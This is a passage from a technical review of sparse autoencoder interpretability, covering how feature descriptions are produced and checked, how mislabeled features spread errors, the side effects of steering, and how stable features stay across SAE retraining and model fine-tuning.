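A visible effect from steering also may not be specific to the feature. Danilov and colleagues steered the model along 50 random directions at each of three layers and applied the same filter they had used for real features, which required an effect in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more groups. Between 40% and 72% of the random directions passed. Most of those had no consistent effect across the different kinds of prompt, compared with only 21% to 26% of the real features. Some real features made the model break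 out of a role and behave like an assistant, but none of the random directions did. As a group, the real features clearly differed from random directions, but a visible effect from any single direction is weak evidence that the effect is specific to it.

People agree less when they have to find the pattern themselves. In the BERT study, two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 8% of the sets from neurons, 18% of the sets from random directions and 38% of the random sets. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because annotators who found different patterns in the same sentences still counted as agreeing. Salient ImageNet's 95% also came from a narrow question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments matched researchers' only moderately on the more open question of whether features were related to gender.

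Human judgment is not always a better standard than automatic tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had graduate students rate descriptions of 100 features. The ratings mostly agreed with the automatic tests, but descriptions based on the words a feature promotes scored somewhat lower than expected on how well they captured the feature's effects. The researchers suggest this is because people have trouble noticing subtle changes across many texts. In a separate comparison, the judge model was better than human annotators at matching a description to steered texts.

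### Training models to describe features

Developers can train a language model to describe a feature from its direction, without giving the model examples to read. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted feature directions into Llama-3.1-8B as if they were words in a prompt, and trained the model to answer with each feature's existing description. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features with automated labels.

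Another language model rated how closely the new descriptions matched the catalog, from 0 to 1, on 1,550 features left out of the training. The average was 0.76, compared with 0.59 for copying the description of the most similar training feature and 0.40 for prompting an untrained copy of Llama in the same way. Training on 0.8% of the examples was enough to match the copying method. A similarly trained Qwen model scored 0.70 when describing Llama's features, lower than Llama itself. The researchers see this as evidence that a model has some advantage in describing its own internals.

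These ratings measure agreement with automated labels, which can be wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also used a simulator to predict activations from each description. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.45 for the trained model's descriptions and 0.43 for the catalog's. The new method seems at least as good as the labels it learned from, but its descriptions still leave most of the variation in activation unpredicted. When the training labels miss absorbed cases or describe only a feature's strongest activations, the model also has no direct way to learn what is missing.

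Other tools, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, describe a whole internal state in words instead of one feature at a time. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team is finding it tractable to translate internal activity into text, but has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

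## What goes wrong when a feature is mislabeled?

A mislabeled feature causes an error on every input where it is active, and more data doesn't make that error smaller. Mistakes in output labels mostly cancel out if raters make them independently. With enough output labels, one wrong verdict on a feature can therefore do more damage than all the mistakes in those labels combined. Experiments on image classifiers, text classifiers and language models have found related kinds of harm, though few tested a person's verdict on an SAE feature directly.

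### How errors spread

Suppose a developer scores each input x with a weighted sum of features:

s(x) = Σ w_i f_i(x)

Here f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, and people choose each weight w_i by judging the feature. If a wrong verdict puts the weight of feature j off by D, the score of input x is off by D × f_j(x). Squaring this and averaging over all inputs gives

mean squared error = D² E[f_j²]

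where E[f_j²] is the average of the feature's squared activation. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the expected error per input is the same whether the developer scores ten inputs or ten million.

Now suppose the developer instead collects M output labels and chooses the weights that fit them best. Each label equals the right score plus an error, and the errors are independent with variance v. If the features are uncorrelated and scaled to have a mean square of 1, each fitted weight is roughly an average over M labels, so its error has a variance of about v/M. Adding this up over d weights gives

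mean squared error ≈ v d / M

The approximation holds when M is much larger than d. This error shrinks as M grows, and it equals the error from the wrong verdict when

M = v d / (D² E[f_j²])

For example, let v = 0.25, so that a typical label is off by half a point, and let the score have 50 weights. Suppose one verdict is wrong by a full point (D = 1), on a feature that activates at 1 on 1% of inputs and at 0 on the rest, so E[f_j²] = 0.01. Then M = 0.25 × 50 / 0.01 = 1,250. Labeling noise adds more mean squared error than the wrong verdict if there are fewer than 1,250 output labels, but only a tenth as much if there are 12,500.

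The number of labels at which the two errors are equal depends heavily on how often the feature is active and how many weights the score has. If the feature is active on 10% of inputs, they are equal at 125 labels. If the score has 2,000 weights, like the ordinary probe on the imaginary language model, they are equal at 50,000. The calculation compares only the methods' accuracy, not the effort they take.

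People who judge many features will probably get several wrong. If three verdicts are each wrong by one point, on features that are each active on 1% of inputs but never together, their errors add up to 0.03, and the break-even point falls to about 417 labels. If two of the features are always active together, errors with the same sign put the score off by 2 points on those inputs and make the squared error four times that of a single mistake, while errors with opposite signs cancel.

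### Biases that raters share

Output labels lose their advantage when raters make the same mistake. Suppose all of them overrate replies that contain feature j, by B points per unit of activation. The fitted weight for that feature then approaches a value that is wrong by B, and the error becomes

mean squared error ≈ B² E[f_j²] + v d / M

More labels reduce only the second term. If B = 1 and the feature is active on 1% of inputs, the error never falls below 0.01, the same error that the single wrong verdict caused. The Chat Arena voters who preferred unsafe replies to refusals had this kind of bias, and a million more votes from them would have taught a reward model that preference more precisely.

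Using one AI system to grade every output makes shared mistakes more likely, because the system may misjudge the same kind of reply each time. The 1,250 labels in the example would then not be 1,250 independent judgments. A shared bias can also be harder to fix than a wrong verdict about a feature, because biased labels may be spread across the whole dataset, while changing one weight corrects a wrong verdict once someone notices it.

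### Four ways to mislabel a feature

The formula treats removing a useful feature and keeping a harmful one as equally bad, although the consequences differ. Both mistakes make the feature's weight wrong by the same amount, since the weight is either 0 when it should have stayed at w_j or w_j when it should have become 0.

When a reviewer labels a harmful feature harmless, the model keeps behaving as it did before the review, but the developer may now trust it too much. Retraining can make this mistake worse. If a reviewer in the biography experiment had switched off most of the gender features but missed one, retraining could have made the model rely more on that feature.

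Removing a useful feature, such as the biography sorter's feature for nursing qualifications, causes errors on inputs that the model used to handle correctly. This mistake is easier to notice than keeping a spurious feature, because it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary labeled data, while a spurious feature still fits the labels.

People can misjudge a feature even when its description is accurate. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) gives the example of "Oscar", which a general sentiment dictionary rates as neutral but which can be high praise in a movie review. Someone who knows exactly which word activates a feature could still dismiss the feature as irrelevant. Knowing more about the task might prevent this error.

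Finally, a developer may judge a feature correctly but miss some cases because the feature covers only part of a concept. Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of inputs, and a developer penalizes a feature that is active on 60% of those requests. The penalty is right wherever it applies, but it misses the other 40% of harmful requests, or 0.4% of all inputs, for example because of absorption. If the developer trains a chatbot against the score, the gap may grow, because the chatbot can avoid the penalty by using wording that leaves the feature inactive.

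### Rare but serious cases

A wrong verdict on a rarely active feature adds little to the average error. If the misjudged feature in the example were active on one input in a million, the mean squared error would be 0.000001. Reducing labeling noise to that level would take 12.5 million output labels.

That conclusion is misleading if the one input in a million is a request for help making a biological weapon. A service that answers 10 million requests a day would get about ten of these daily. A developer can account for this by multiplying each squared error by c(x), the harm a mistake on that input would do. The feature's contribution then becomes D² E[c f_j²]. If a mistake on the rare requests is a million times as harmful as an ordinary one, the wrong verdict is as bad as an ordinary one-point error on every input.

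Labeling random outputs would probably not reveal the problem, because a sample of 1,250 inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of including one such request. Judging features is attractive for rare cases because a person can find a few examples and make a judgment that covers the rest. But if that judgment is wrong, ordinary accuracy will barely change, and there may be no output labels that show the mistake. How often a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to how carefully someone should judge it.

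### Training on noisy concept labels

The most systematic measurements of the effects of wrong labels inside a model come from experiments on concept bottleneck models. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained such models to recognize 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as "grey back", and ran a similar experiment on other animals. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability.

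The table shows accuracy in percent. The fourth column gives the result when the researchers replaced every concept prediction with the true value at test time.

| Concept labels flipped | Bird concepts | Bird species | Bird species, all concepts corrected | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 | 86.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 95.7 | 82.3 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 |

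A fairly small loss in concept accuracy led to a large loss in species accuracy. With 112 concepts, a drop from 96.5% to 85.4% accuracy raises the number of wrong concepts per photograph from about 4 to about 16, and similar species may differ in only a few concepts.

Flipping 40% of the labels removes most of the signal, even though these errors were independent and so tend to average out. The difference in average label between photographs with and without a concept falls from 1 to 0.2, so measuring it takes about 25 times as many examples. The problem is worst for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of photographs, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 3% of photographs correctly marked as having it and 38% wrongly marked, so only about 7% of the positive labels are right.

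The damage was also concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which lost more accuracy than average. With 40% noise, the model got these concepts right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the classification were all in this vulnerable group. Overall accuracy was still 85.4%, despite the failures in the concepts that mattered most. Feature verdicts could likewise have a high average success rate but fail on the features that matter most.

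The test with every concept corrected comes closest to showing the effect of a wrong verdict. The final stage received the right concepts but still used the weights it had learned during training. After training with 40% noise, it named the species correctly only 53.1% of the time, less often than the model trained on clean labels did without corrections. For one sparrow, the noise had greatly reduced the weight on "grey back", one of the bird's most informative concepts.

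Flipping only the output labels, which name the species, barely affected accuracy, while flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as flipping both. Park and colleagues attribute this to the final stage being a single layer of weights, with little capacity to memorize wrong species labels. The derivation above also predicts less damage when there are fewer weights to fit.

These concept labels are still judgments about individual images. The experiment did not directly test a person's verdict that a concept is irrelevant, which would affect all the images at once. Real labeling errors are also less random. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that labelers get tired or disagree about subjective concepts. Even a correct label can become wrong during training if random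 cropping cuts the bird's beak out of the photograph. They found that wrong concept labels could reduce performance by up to 25%. Their remedy is a training method that assumes only that a given label is better than the model's own guess. It did better than standard training on three datasets, both with and without added noise.

In a weighted sum, an error of e in the measured value of concept j also changes the score by w_j × e, so errors in the most heavily weighted concepts change the score most. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead compares all the predicted concepts with the pattern expected for each class and picks the closest match. This method was more robust to errors than a weighted sum, perhaps because one wrong concept is less likely to decide the outcome.

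### People editing a text classifier

Wu and colleagues tested whether people improve a classifier by judging its features. They recruited 25 students and researchers with some machine learning experience. Each participant received a classifier that was trained on 400 movie reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. Participants judged the 56 features that seemed most informative.

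For each feature, participants saw ten short excerpts containing it and the classifier's F1 score on a separate set of 100 reviews, with and without the feature. If they judged the feature irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier. On average, participants removed 28 of the 56 features.

The average F1 on those 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so the edits appeared to be working. The improvement did not carry over to 2,500 reviews that participants had no feedback about, where F1 fell from 0.774 to 0.763. That drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the study does not establish that the edits made the classifier worse.

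The feedback may have misled participants because it came from only 100 reviews. The F1 scores with and without a feature typically differed by 0.04 to 0.05, which amounts to roughly four or five changed classifications. Over 56 decisions, a participant could have made many changes to the classifier that suited those reviews by chance. But participants relied less on the scores than on whether a word sounded positive or negative. Wu and colleagues could not tell what distinguished participants who improved their classifiers from those who didn't.

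They then ran 97,200 simulations of users who accepted or rejected edits by simple rules, with different datasets and types of classifier. The edits tended to help when the developer had 500 labeled examples, had no clear effect with 1,000, and tended to hurt with 5,000. This fits the derivation above, in which errors from output labels shrink as labels accumulate but errors in feature verdicts do not. It may also explain why Raghavan and colleagues, whose classifiers had few labeled documents, found judging words useful.

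The changes in accuracy were generally small compared with the effect of more labels, partly because a retrained classifier could replace the words it lost with others. Wu and colleagues suggest that labeling more data may be a better use of people's time. They also describe an earlier study by Das and others in which ordinary users' judgments of words helped less than ideal judgments did. Some algorithms that used such judgments did worse than algorithms that ignored them.

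Despite these results, judging SAE features may still work in the cases where it seems most promising. The movie reviews already contained the information needed to tell useful features from useless ones, unlike the labels in the biography experiment, and the participants were mostly second-guessing that information. The program also treated every judgment as final. Wu and colleagues propose treating judgments as uncertain suggestions instead, so that a bad one can be corrected using the data.

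### Side effects of choosing features by description

The linear formula assumes that changing a feature has a known, fixed effect. Inside a language model, the effect depends on how later layers use the feature, which may not be clear from its description.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The researchers chose the features based on the text that activated them, then steered each one and measured the model's answers on several sets of multiple-choice questions.

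One feature, described as "gender bias awareness", was active on discussions of gender bias, but changing it from strongly suppressed to strongly amplified raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The description gave the feature's topic but not its effect on bias, so a developer who amplified it to make the model less biased might make it more biased. In another test, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration raised it by only 3.9%.

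Some features' descriptions predicted the effects of steering well. Amplifying a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced scores for all nine kinds of bias tested, with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic also found in preliminary tests that written instructions to the model had side effects comparable to steering's, so unexpected effects are not unique to features. Anthropic's results came from a small share of the model's features and contained some sampling noise.

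Even a feature that has the intended effect can cause other damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that were active when Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They tested which of these features increased refusals, chose the most consistent one, and held its activation at a high value. The table shows the results in percent. Refusal rates are for one set of prompts, WildGuard. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

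| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Written safety instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so the lower scores reflect worse answers. The label "refusal" would have described this feature's main effect correctly, but no one would have learned from it that amplifying the feature could cut mathematics scores by more than half.

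Part of the damage probably comes from holding the feature's activation at 10 or 12, which makes it strongly active on every input, including arithmetic problems where it would normally be inactive. Switching a feature off affects the model only on inputs where the feature was active. These experiments are therefore better evidence about the risks of amplifying a misdescribed feature than about the risks of switching one off.

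*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers one explanation for why descriptions mislead. The researchers measured how closely each feature in two Gemma models matched the words that activated it, and how strongly it promoted related words in the output. Few features scored high on both. Features in early layers mostly detected patterns in the input, while features in late layers mostly influenced the output. When they strongly amplified a feature that detected the word "primary", the model repeated "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

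A feature's effect can also change with how strongly it is steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of a small Qwen model that was active when the model disclaimed having feelings or experiences as an AI. The unmodified model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero. At a moderate setting, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although many of those answers were not fully coherent.

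They also found that misjudging several features together may do more harm than the sum of the separate errors. Suppressing any one of three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder left the model able to write recipes and explain how to change a tire. Suppressing all three at the same setting often damaged these answers, and by a strict test, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text. Random changes that distorted the internal state by a similar amount produced such text in only 6 of 2,400 answers. A reviewer who tested each feature separately would have missed this. The researchers suppressed the features by subtracting a fixed amount at every token, which is harsher than switching them off.

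*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four language models. Steering a feature often had inconsistent effects across contexts and disturbed other features. Simple statistics computed before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, partly predicted which features would have these side effects. The most useful statistic differed from model to model, so a developer could not rely on one rule for all of them.

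### How much error can learning tolerate?

A learning algorithm can tolerate some mistaken feature judgments if it collects several before acting on them. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proves this for a setting where a teacher corrects a learner one example at a time.

The learner predicts a label for a new example and justifies the prediction by showing an earlier example with the same label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that distinguishes the two examples. For instance, if the learner calls a zebra a horse and points to an earlier horse, the teacher might answer "zebra" and "stripes".

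The proof assumes that the examples fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. If the teacher never makes a mistake, the learner makes at most on the order of m² wrong predictions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which is encouraging for SAEs with tens of thousands of features.

Dasgupta and Sabato then allow up to k exceptions, which are examples that don't fit their group and on which the teacher may give misleading features. At most s of these exceptions may lead the teacher to name the same feature in correcting the same group. The number of wrong predictions is then at most

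(m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

With 10 groups and no exceptions, the limit is 110. With 20 exceptions, of which at most 2 are similar, it rises to 1,470. If all 20 could be similar, it is 6,330. Repeated mistakes of the same kind therefore raise the limit much more than scattered ones.

To guard against wrong corrections, the algorithm adds a feature to one of its rules only after the teacher has named that feature s + 1 times, so at least one of those corrections must be sound. It also deletes rules that become too long or attract too many conflicting corrections. If it accepted every correction as true, a single exception could, in the worst case, turn a one-group concept into one with more groups than there are features. For an SAE with 65,000 features, that could mean over 65,000 groups.

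These assumptions exclude a teacher who consistently misunderstands a feature. If someone always gives "international" as the sign of world news, the mistakes are all similar, and s grows with the number of examples. Dasgupta and Sabato also prove a result for examples drawn at random, where exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. The upper limit on the learner's error rate then falls as the learner sees more examples, but it does not reach zero, because part of it depends on how common the exceptions are.

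The protection also requires the teacher to judge a feature again with new examples, so feature verdicts save less effort than they are supposed to.

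## How can mislabeled features be caught, and how long does a judgment last?

An overseer can catch many mislabeled features by reading random examples, changing the feature to see what happens, asking several people, and labeling a few outputs. Each check misses some kinds of error. Even a judgment that passes every check can become outdated, because retraining the SAE often replaces many of its features, and fine-tuning the model can change which features are active.

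### Reading random activations

The first check is to read a random sample of all the passages that activate the feature, not just the strongest. Suppose the feature misfires on a share p of them, meaning that the passage does not fit the description. The chance that n random passages contain no misfire is

(1 − p)^n

If a feature's misfire rate is 5%, the chance of finding no misfires in 60 passages is 4.6%. Someone who finds none in 60 can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. A single misfire raises that limit to 7.7%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 passages without a misfire. Reading 60 passages of 25 words takes about six minutes, so auditing all 67 features from the biography experiment would take nearly seven hours.

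If most of a feature's activations are weak, most of the sample will be too, and the audit will reveal little about the strong ones. The overseer could instead read 20 passages from each of three ranges of strength, but finding no misfires would only set an upper limit of about 14% on the misfire rate in each range.

Testing many features also lets some bad ones through by luck. If all 67 features misfired 5% of the time, about three would still pass with no misfires in 60 passages. To be 95% confident about all 67, the overseer would need about 140 passages without a misfire for each feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the usual ways of validating features in interpretability research don't control the share of false discoveries.

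This audit finds descriptions that are too narrow, such as "female pronouns" for a feature that also responds to hospital vocabulary. To find inputs that should activate the feature but don't, the overseer needs passages chosen to fit the description.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) test for both errors. A language model writes prompts that fit the description and near misses that don't. The description passes if the feature is active on at least 80% of the fitting prompts and inactive on at least 80% of the near misses. Their system, DAFI, rewrites descriptions that fail. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, its descriptions scored 91.4 out of 100, compared with 78.3 for *SAGE* (2025), a system designed for features that respond to several distinct patterns.

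DAFI can also put every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and record which tokens activate the feature. For a single feature, this takes about an eighth as much text as the usual search through a large collection. It would show that the neuron described as "days of the week" does not activate on "Thursday". However, a template this short can miss features that need more context to activate.

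### Changing the feature

The next check is to switch the feature off or amplify it and compare the effect with the description. The overseer should write down the expected effect beforehand, since almost any result can seem to fit afterwards.

To score a description of a feature's effect, Liu and colleagues amplify the feature where it is most active and record which next words become more or less likely. A judge model marks the words that fit the description. The score is the share of the total increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for words that fit it but became less likely. A description that covers 80% of the increase, with a penalty of 0.2, scores 0.6, above the passing threshold of 0.5.

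The researchers then examined 215 features that had accurate descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. The two descriptions named the same concept for only 29.3% of features. For 63.7%, the concepts differed but were clearly related. For example, one feature was active on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For the remaining 7%, the concepts had no apparent connection. One of these features was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". The researchers sorted the features with help from a language model, so the exact shares depend partly on the model's classifications.

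A feature that doesn't promote its own topic is therefore not necessarily mislabeled, but a difference between what activates a feature and what it promotes can affect how someone judges the feature. One feature in the study was active on "alone" and promoted "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", so someone who had approved it as a harmless feature for solitude might reconsider.

This check finds descriptions that are right about what activates a feature but wrong about what the feature does, as with Anthropic's feature for gender bias awareness. It doesn't find bad verdicts, because a feature such as the one for maternity wards can have the predicted effect and still be hard to judge. The check can also make a correct description look wrong, because switching off one feature may change little if others carry the same information.

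### Asking several people

Having several people judge a feature independently catches careless mistakes and shows which features are hard to judge. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. The overseer can get the same error rate by asking two people and bringing in a third only when they disagree, which would happen for 18% of features. For 67 features, this takes about 146 judgments instead of 201.

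Extra judges don't help with mistakes that everyone makes, just as extra output labels don't remove a shared bias. Judges are especially likely to share a mistake if they all read the same top examples, so each should get a different random sample, preferably from a different collection of text. If the feature's top examples differ between collections, as they did for neurons in BERT, the judges will disagree and the overseer will know to look again.

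### Labeling outputs where two scores disagree

The last check uses a small number of output labels. Suppose a developer has two systems that accept or reject outputs, one based on feature verdicts and the other trained on output labels. The systems disagree on 400 of 10,000 outputs. A random sample of 50 from the 10,000 would include only about two of these disagreements, so the developer labels 50 of the 400 instead.

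Wherever the two systems agree, they are both right or both wrong. The difference in their accuracy therefore depends only on the disagreements:

accuracy difference = d × (a − b)

Here d is the share of outputs on which the two systems disagree, and a and b are the shares of those disagreements on which the feature-based and label-based systems are right. If the feature-based system is right on 10 of the 50 disagreements, the difference in accuracy is 0.04 × (0.2 − 0.8), so that system is about 2.4 percentage points less accurate. If the same feature is strongly active in 30 of that system's 40 mistakes, someone should judge that feature again first.

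This check can find a wrong verdict even when the description is correct, as long as the verdict changes decisions. It misses errors that both systems share. If the person judging features dislikes refusals as much as the Chat Arena voters did, the two systems will agree on the unsafe replies and nobody will check them. The check also fails if nobody can label the disagreements correctly, for example because the statements are too complicated for people to evaluate.

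### Splitting one budget

A person with limited time has to divide it between features and outputs. In simulations with movie reviews, Melville and Sindhwani made this choice at random, so that each query was about a review with probability 0.36 and about a word otherwise. The program needed more than 4,000 queries to reach 77% accuracy when it also picked the specific reviews and words at random, but only 500 when it picked the reviews with the least certain predictions and the words expected to help most. The second version started with 90 more labeled reviews, far too few to explain the difference.

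To estimate how much a word would help, the program retrained the classifier with each possible answer, measured the improvement, and weighted it by how likely that answer was. Melville and Sindhwani proposed extending this to queries with different costs, though they did not test it:

value of query q = Σ P(answer k) × U(answer k) / cost of q

U is the improvement from that answer. The program would then ask the question with the most improvement per unit of cost, whether it was about a feature or an output.

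People also skip features they cannot judge, which takes time without producing a verdict. Druck and colleagues accounted for this by giving each round a budget of one minute. The program asked about the highest-ranked feature and deducted the typical time for an answer or a skip. It continued until the minute was used up, then retrained. If p is the chance of an answer, the value of a feature query per unit of time is

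p × U / (p × t_answer + (1 − p) × t_skip)

Karamanolakis and colleagues link the two kinds of query. An expert first labels an uncertain example. Their program then proposes rules that cover that example and agree with the label, so the expert judges each rule with a relevant text in view. They suspect this makes rules quicker to judge, but did not measure how long judgments took. An overseer could do the same with SAE features by labeling an output and then judging the features that contributed most to its score.

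They also tested more than 1,000 combinations of rules and classifiers on each of six datasets. How often the rules were right mattered more than how many examples they covered. If this also holds for SAE features, a person should start with features that respond consistently to one thing, even if other features are active more often.

Suppose an overseer has 300 minutes. Judging a feature takes two minutes and skipping one takes one minute. The overseer judges 80% of the features the program shows, so each query takes 1.8 minutes on average. Labeling an output takes one minute and prevents about 3 errors per 10,000 outputs. Judging one of the ten most promising features prevents 40 errors per 10,000 outputs, or about 18 per minute when skips are included. If the benefit halves with each further group of ten, the rates for the next three groups are about 9, 4.4 and 2.2 per minute.

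The overseer should therefore ask about 30 features, which takes 54 minutes, and then switch to outputs, because asking about a fourth group of features is worth less than labeling outputs. Auditing the ten most influential features with 60 passages each takes another 60 minutes. That leaves time for 186 output labels, 50 of which could go to disagreements. The benefits are invented, and anyone running a real program would have to estimate them again after each round. But people in Settles's study mostly worked in the same order, starting with features.

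### Training the SAE again

None of these checks shows whether retraining the SAE would produce the same feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the features of one SAE with those of another to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if the directions that detect and represent it each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

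By this standard, two SAEs for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good descriptions. One, whose description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a detection test, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its closest match in another SAE had little in common with it.

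Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that if features change this much, people have to describe them again for every new SAE. They report better results, with an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features in a Pythia model, after choosing training settings to maximize this number. Similarity averaged 0.96 for the most common features but 0.51 for the rarest. The low similarity for rare features is a drawback because reusable verdicts are most attractive for rare but serious cases.

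Song and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of paired features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a vector similarity above 0.58, about 83% of all pairs, averaged 8.3, while pairs with the least similar vectors averaged 1.7. Vector similarity is therefore a reasonable first test of whether a description can be reused.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the features reappeared almost every time, and about a tenth almost never did. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that represent features, which is one reason the 75% figure may be higher than Paulo and Belrose's. Removing the unstable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter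 as many stable ones.

They suggest that many unstable features result from an arbitrary choice of axes. Two people can describe every point on a map using different pairs of axes, and neither pair is more correct. Similarly, the unstable features in different SAEs covered much the same region of the model's internal states but divided it differently. A judgment about one of these features may therefore depend on a division that isn't present in another SAE.

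Stability can also reveal what description scores miss in untrained models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared from one SAE to another. Longer training reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. It worked better to pool features from several SAEs, remove duplicates, and build a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the model's states about as well as an ordinary one. An overseer could judge only these features, but would need to train several SAEs first.

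*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that in some models, one very large component dominates the internal states. In those models, the features with the largest ablation effects often just rebuild that component, and they change with the SAE's training seed. Ranking features by their influence, as SHIFT does, could therefore lead people to judge features that an SAE trained with a different seed won't have.

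### Fine-tuning the model

Developers who fine-tune a model can keep using the old SAE, so that each judgment still refers to the same direction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* does this and looks for features whose activations have changed. It contrasts this method with an earlier proposal to fine-tune the SAE too, then examine the features that moved most. With either method, an old description may no longer fit its feature.

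The effect of fine-tuning on features varies greatly. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the original features were preserved, and the old SAE reconstructed the new states worse than an output of all zeros would. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models preserved 43%, and penalizing changes to the model's final image representations preserved 67%.

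Language models have shown smaller changes. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features at the layer it studied. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, an SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested. But an SAE can still reconstruct the model's states well overall when a few important features have changed, so the overseer still has to check the features that were judged.

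Developers can also protect the features during fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues penalize changes that the SAE's features cannot express, as well as any feature that becomes active on an image where it was inactive before. The resulting models matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on ImageNet and on altered versions of it. The penalties preserve the set of features the model uses, but the model can still change how much weight it gives each one.

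### Changing the inputs

New inputs can make a judgment wrong even if the model and SAE stay the same. Danilov and colleagues tested for this by rewording prompts, such as replacing "You are" with "Respond as". They dropped features active in fewer than 40% of samples under any rewording of a role-playing prompt. For storytelling, they also had the model continue a story that had already begun. About 60% of the features found only in storytelling survived a reworded instruction but failed this second test. These features seem to concern starting a story, but someone might have labeled them as features for stories in general.

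Some features carry over to very different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) finds that classifiers built on SAE features can work across languages. But a classifier combines many features and can succeed even if several of them change meaning, so each judged feature still needs an audit of randomly sampled activations on the new inputs.

### Carrying descriptions to the next version

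When both the model and its SAE change, developers can try to match new features to old ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes a method for doing this when the two models represent information in different spaces. The method fits a linear map, plus a constant offset, from one model's internal states to the other's and uses it to transfer the SAE. The old descriptions are then a starting point for describing the new features.

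Another option is to reuse the tool that writes descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe features and applies it directly to other SAEs trained on the same model. Small adapters let it describe features from other models. This saves work on the descriptions, but people still have to decide whether the new model should use each feature.

The table shows how many of the 67 biography features someone would have to judge again, at two minutes each, if the published rates applied.

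| Change | Features that carry over | Features to judge again | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE, Llama 3 8B rate | 30% | 47 | 94 |
| New SAE, small Pythia rate | 42% | 39 | 78 |
| New SAE, GPT-2 rate | 75% | 17 | 34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, CLIP rate | 19% | 54 | 108 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes, CLIP rate | 67% | 22 | 44 |

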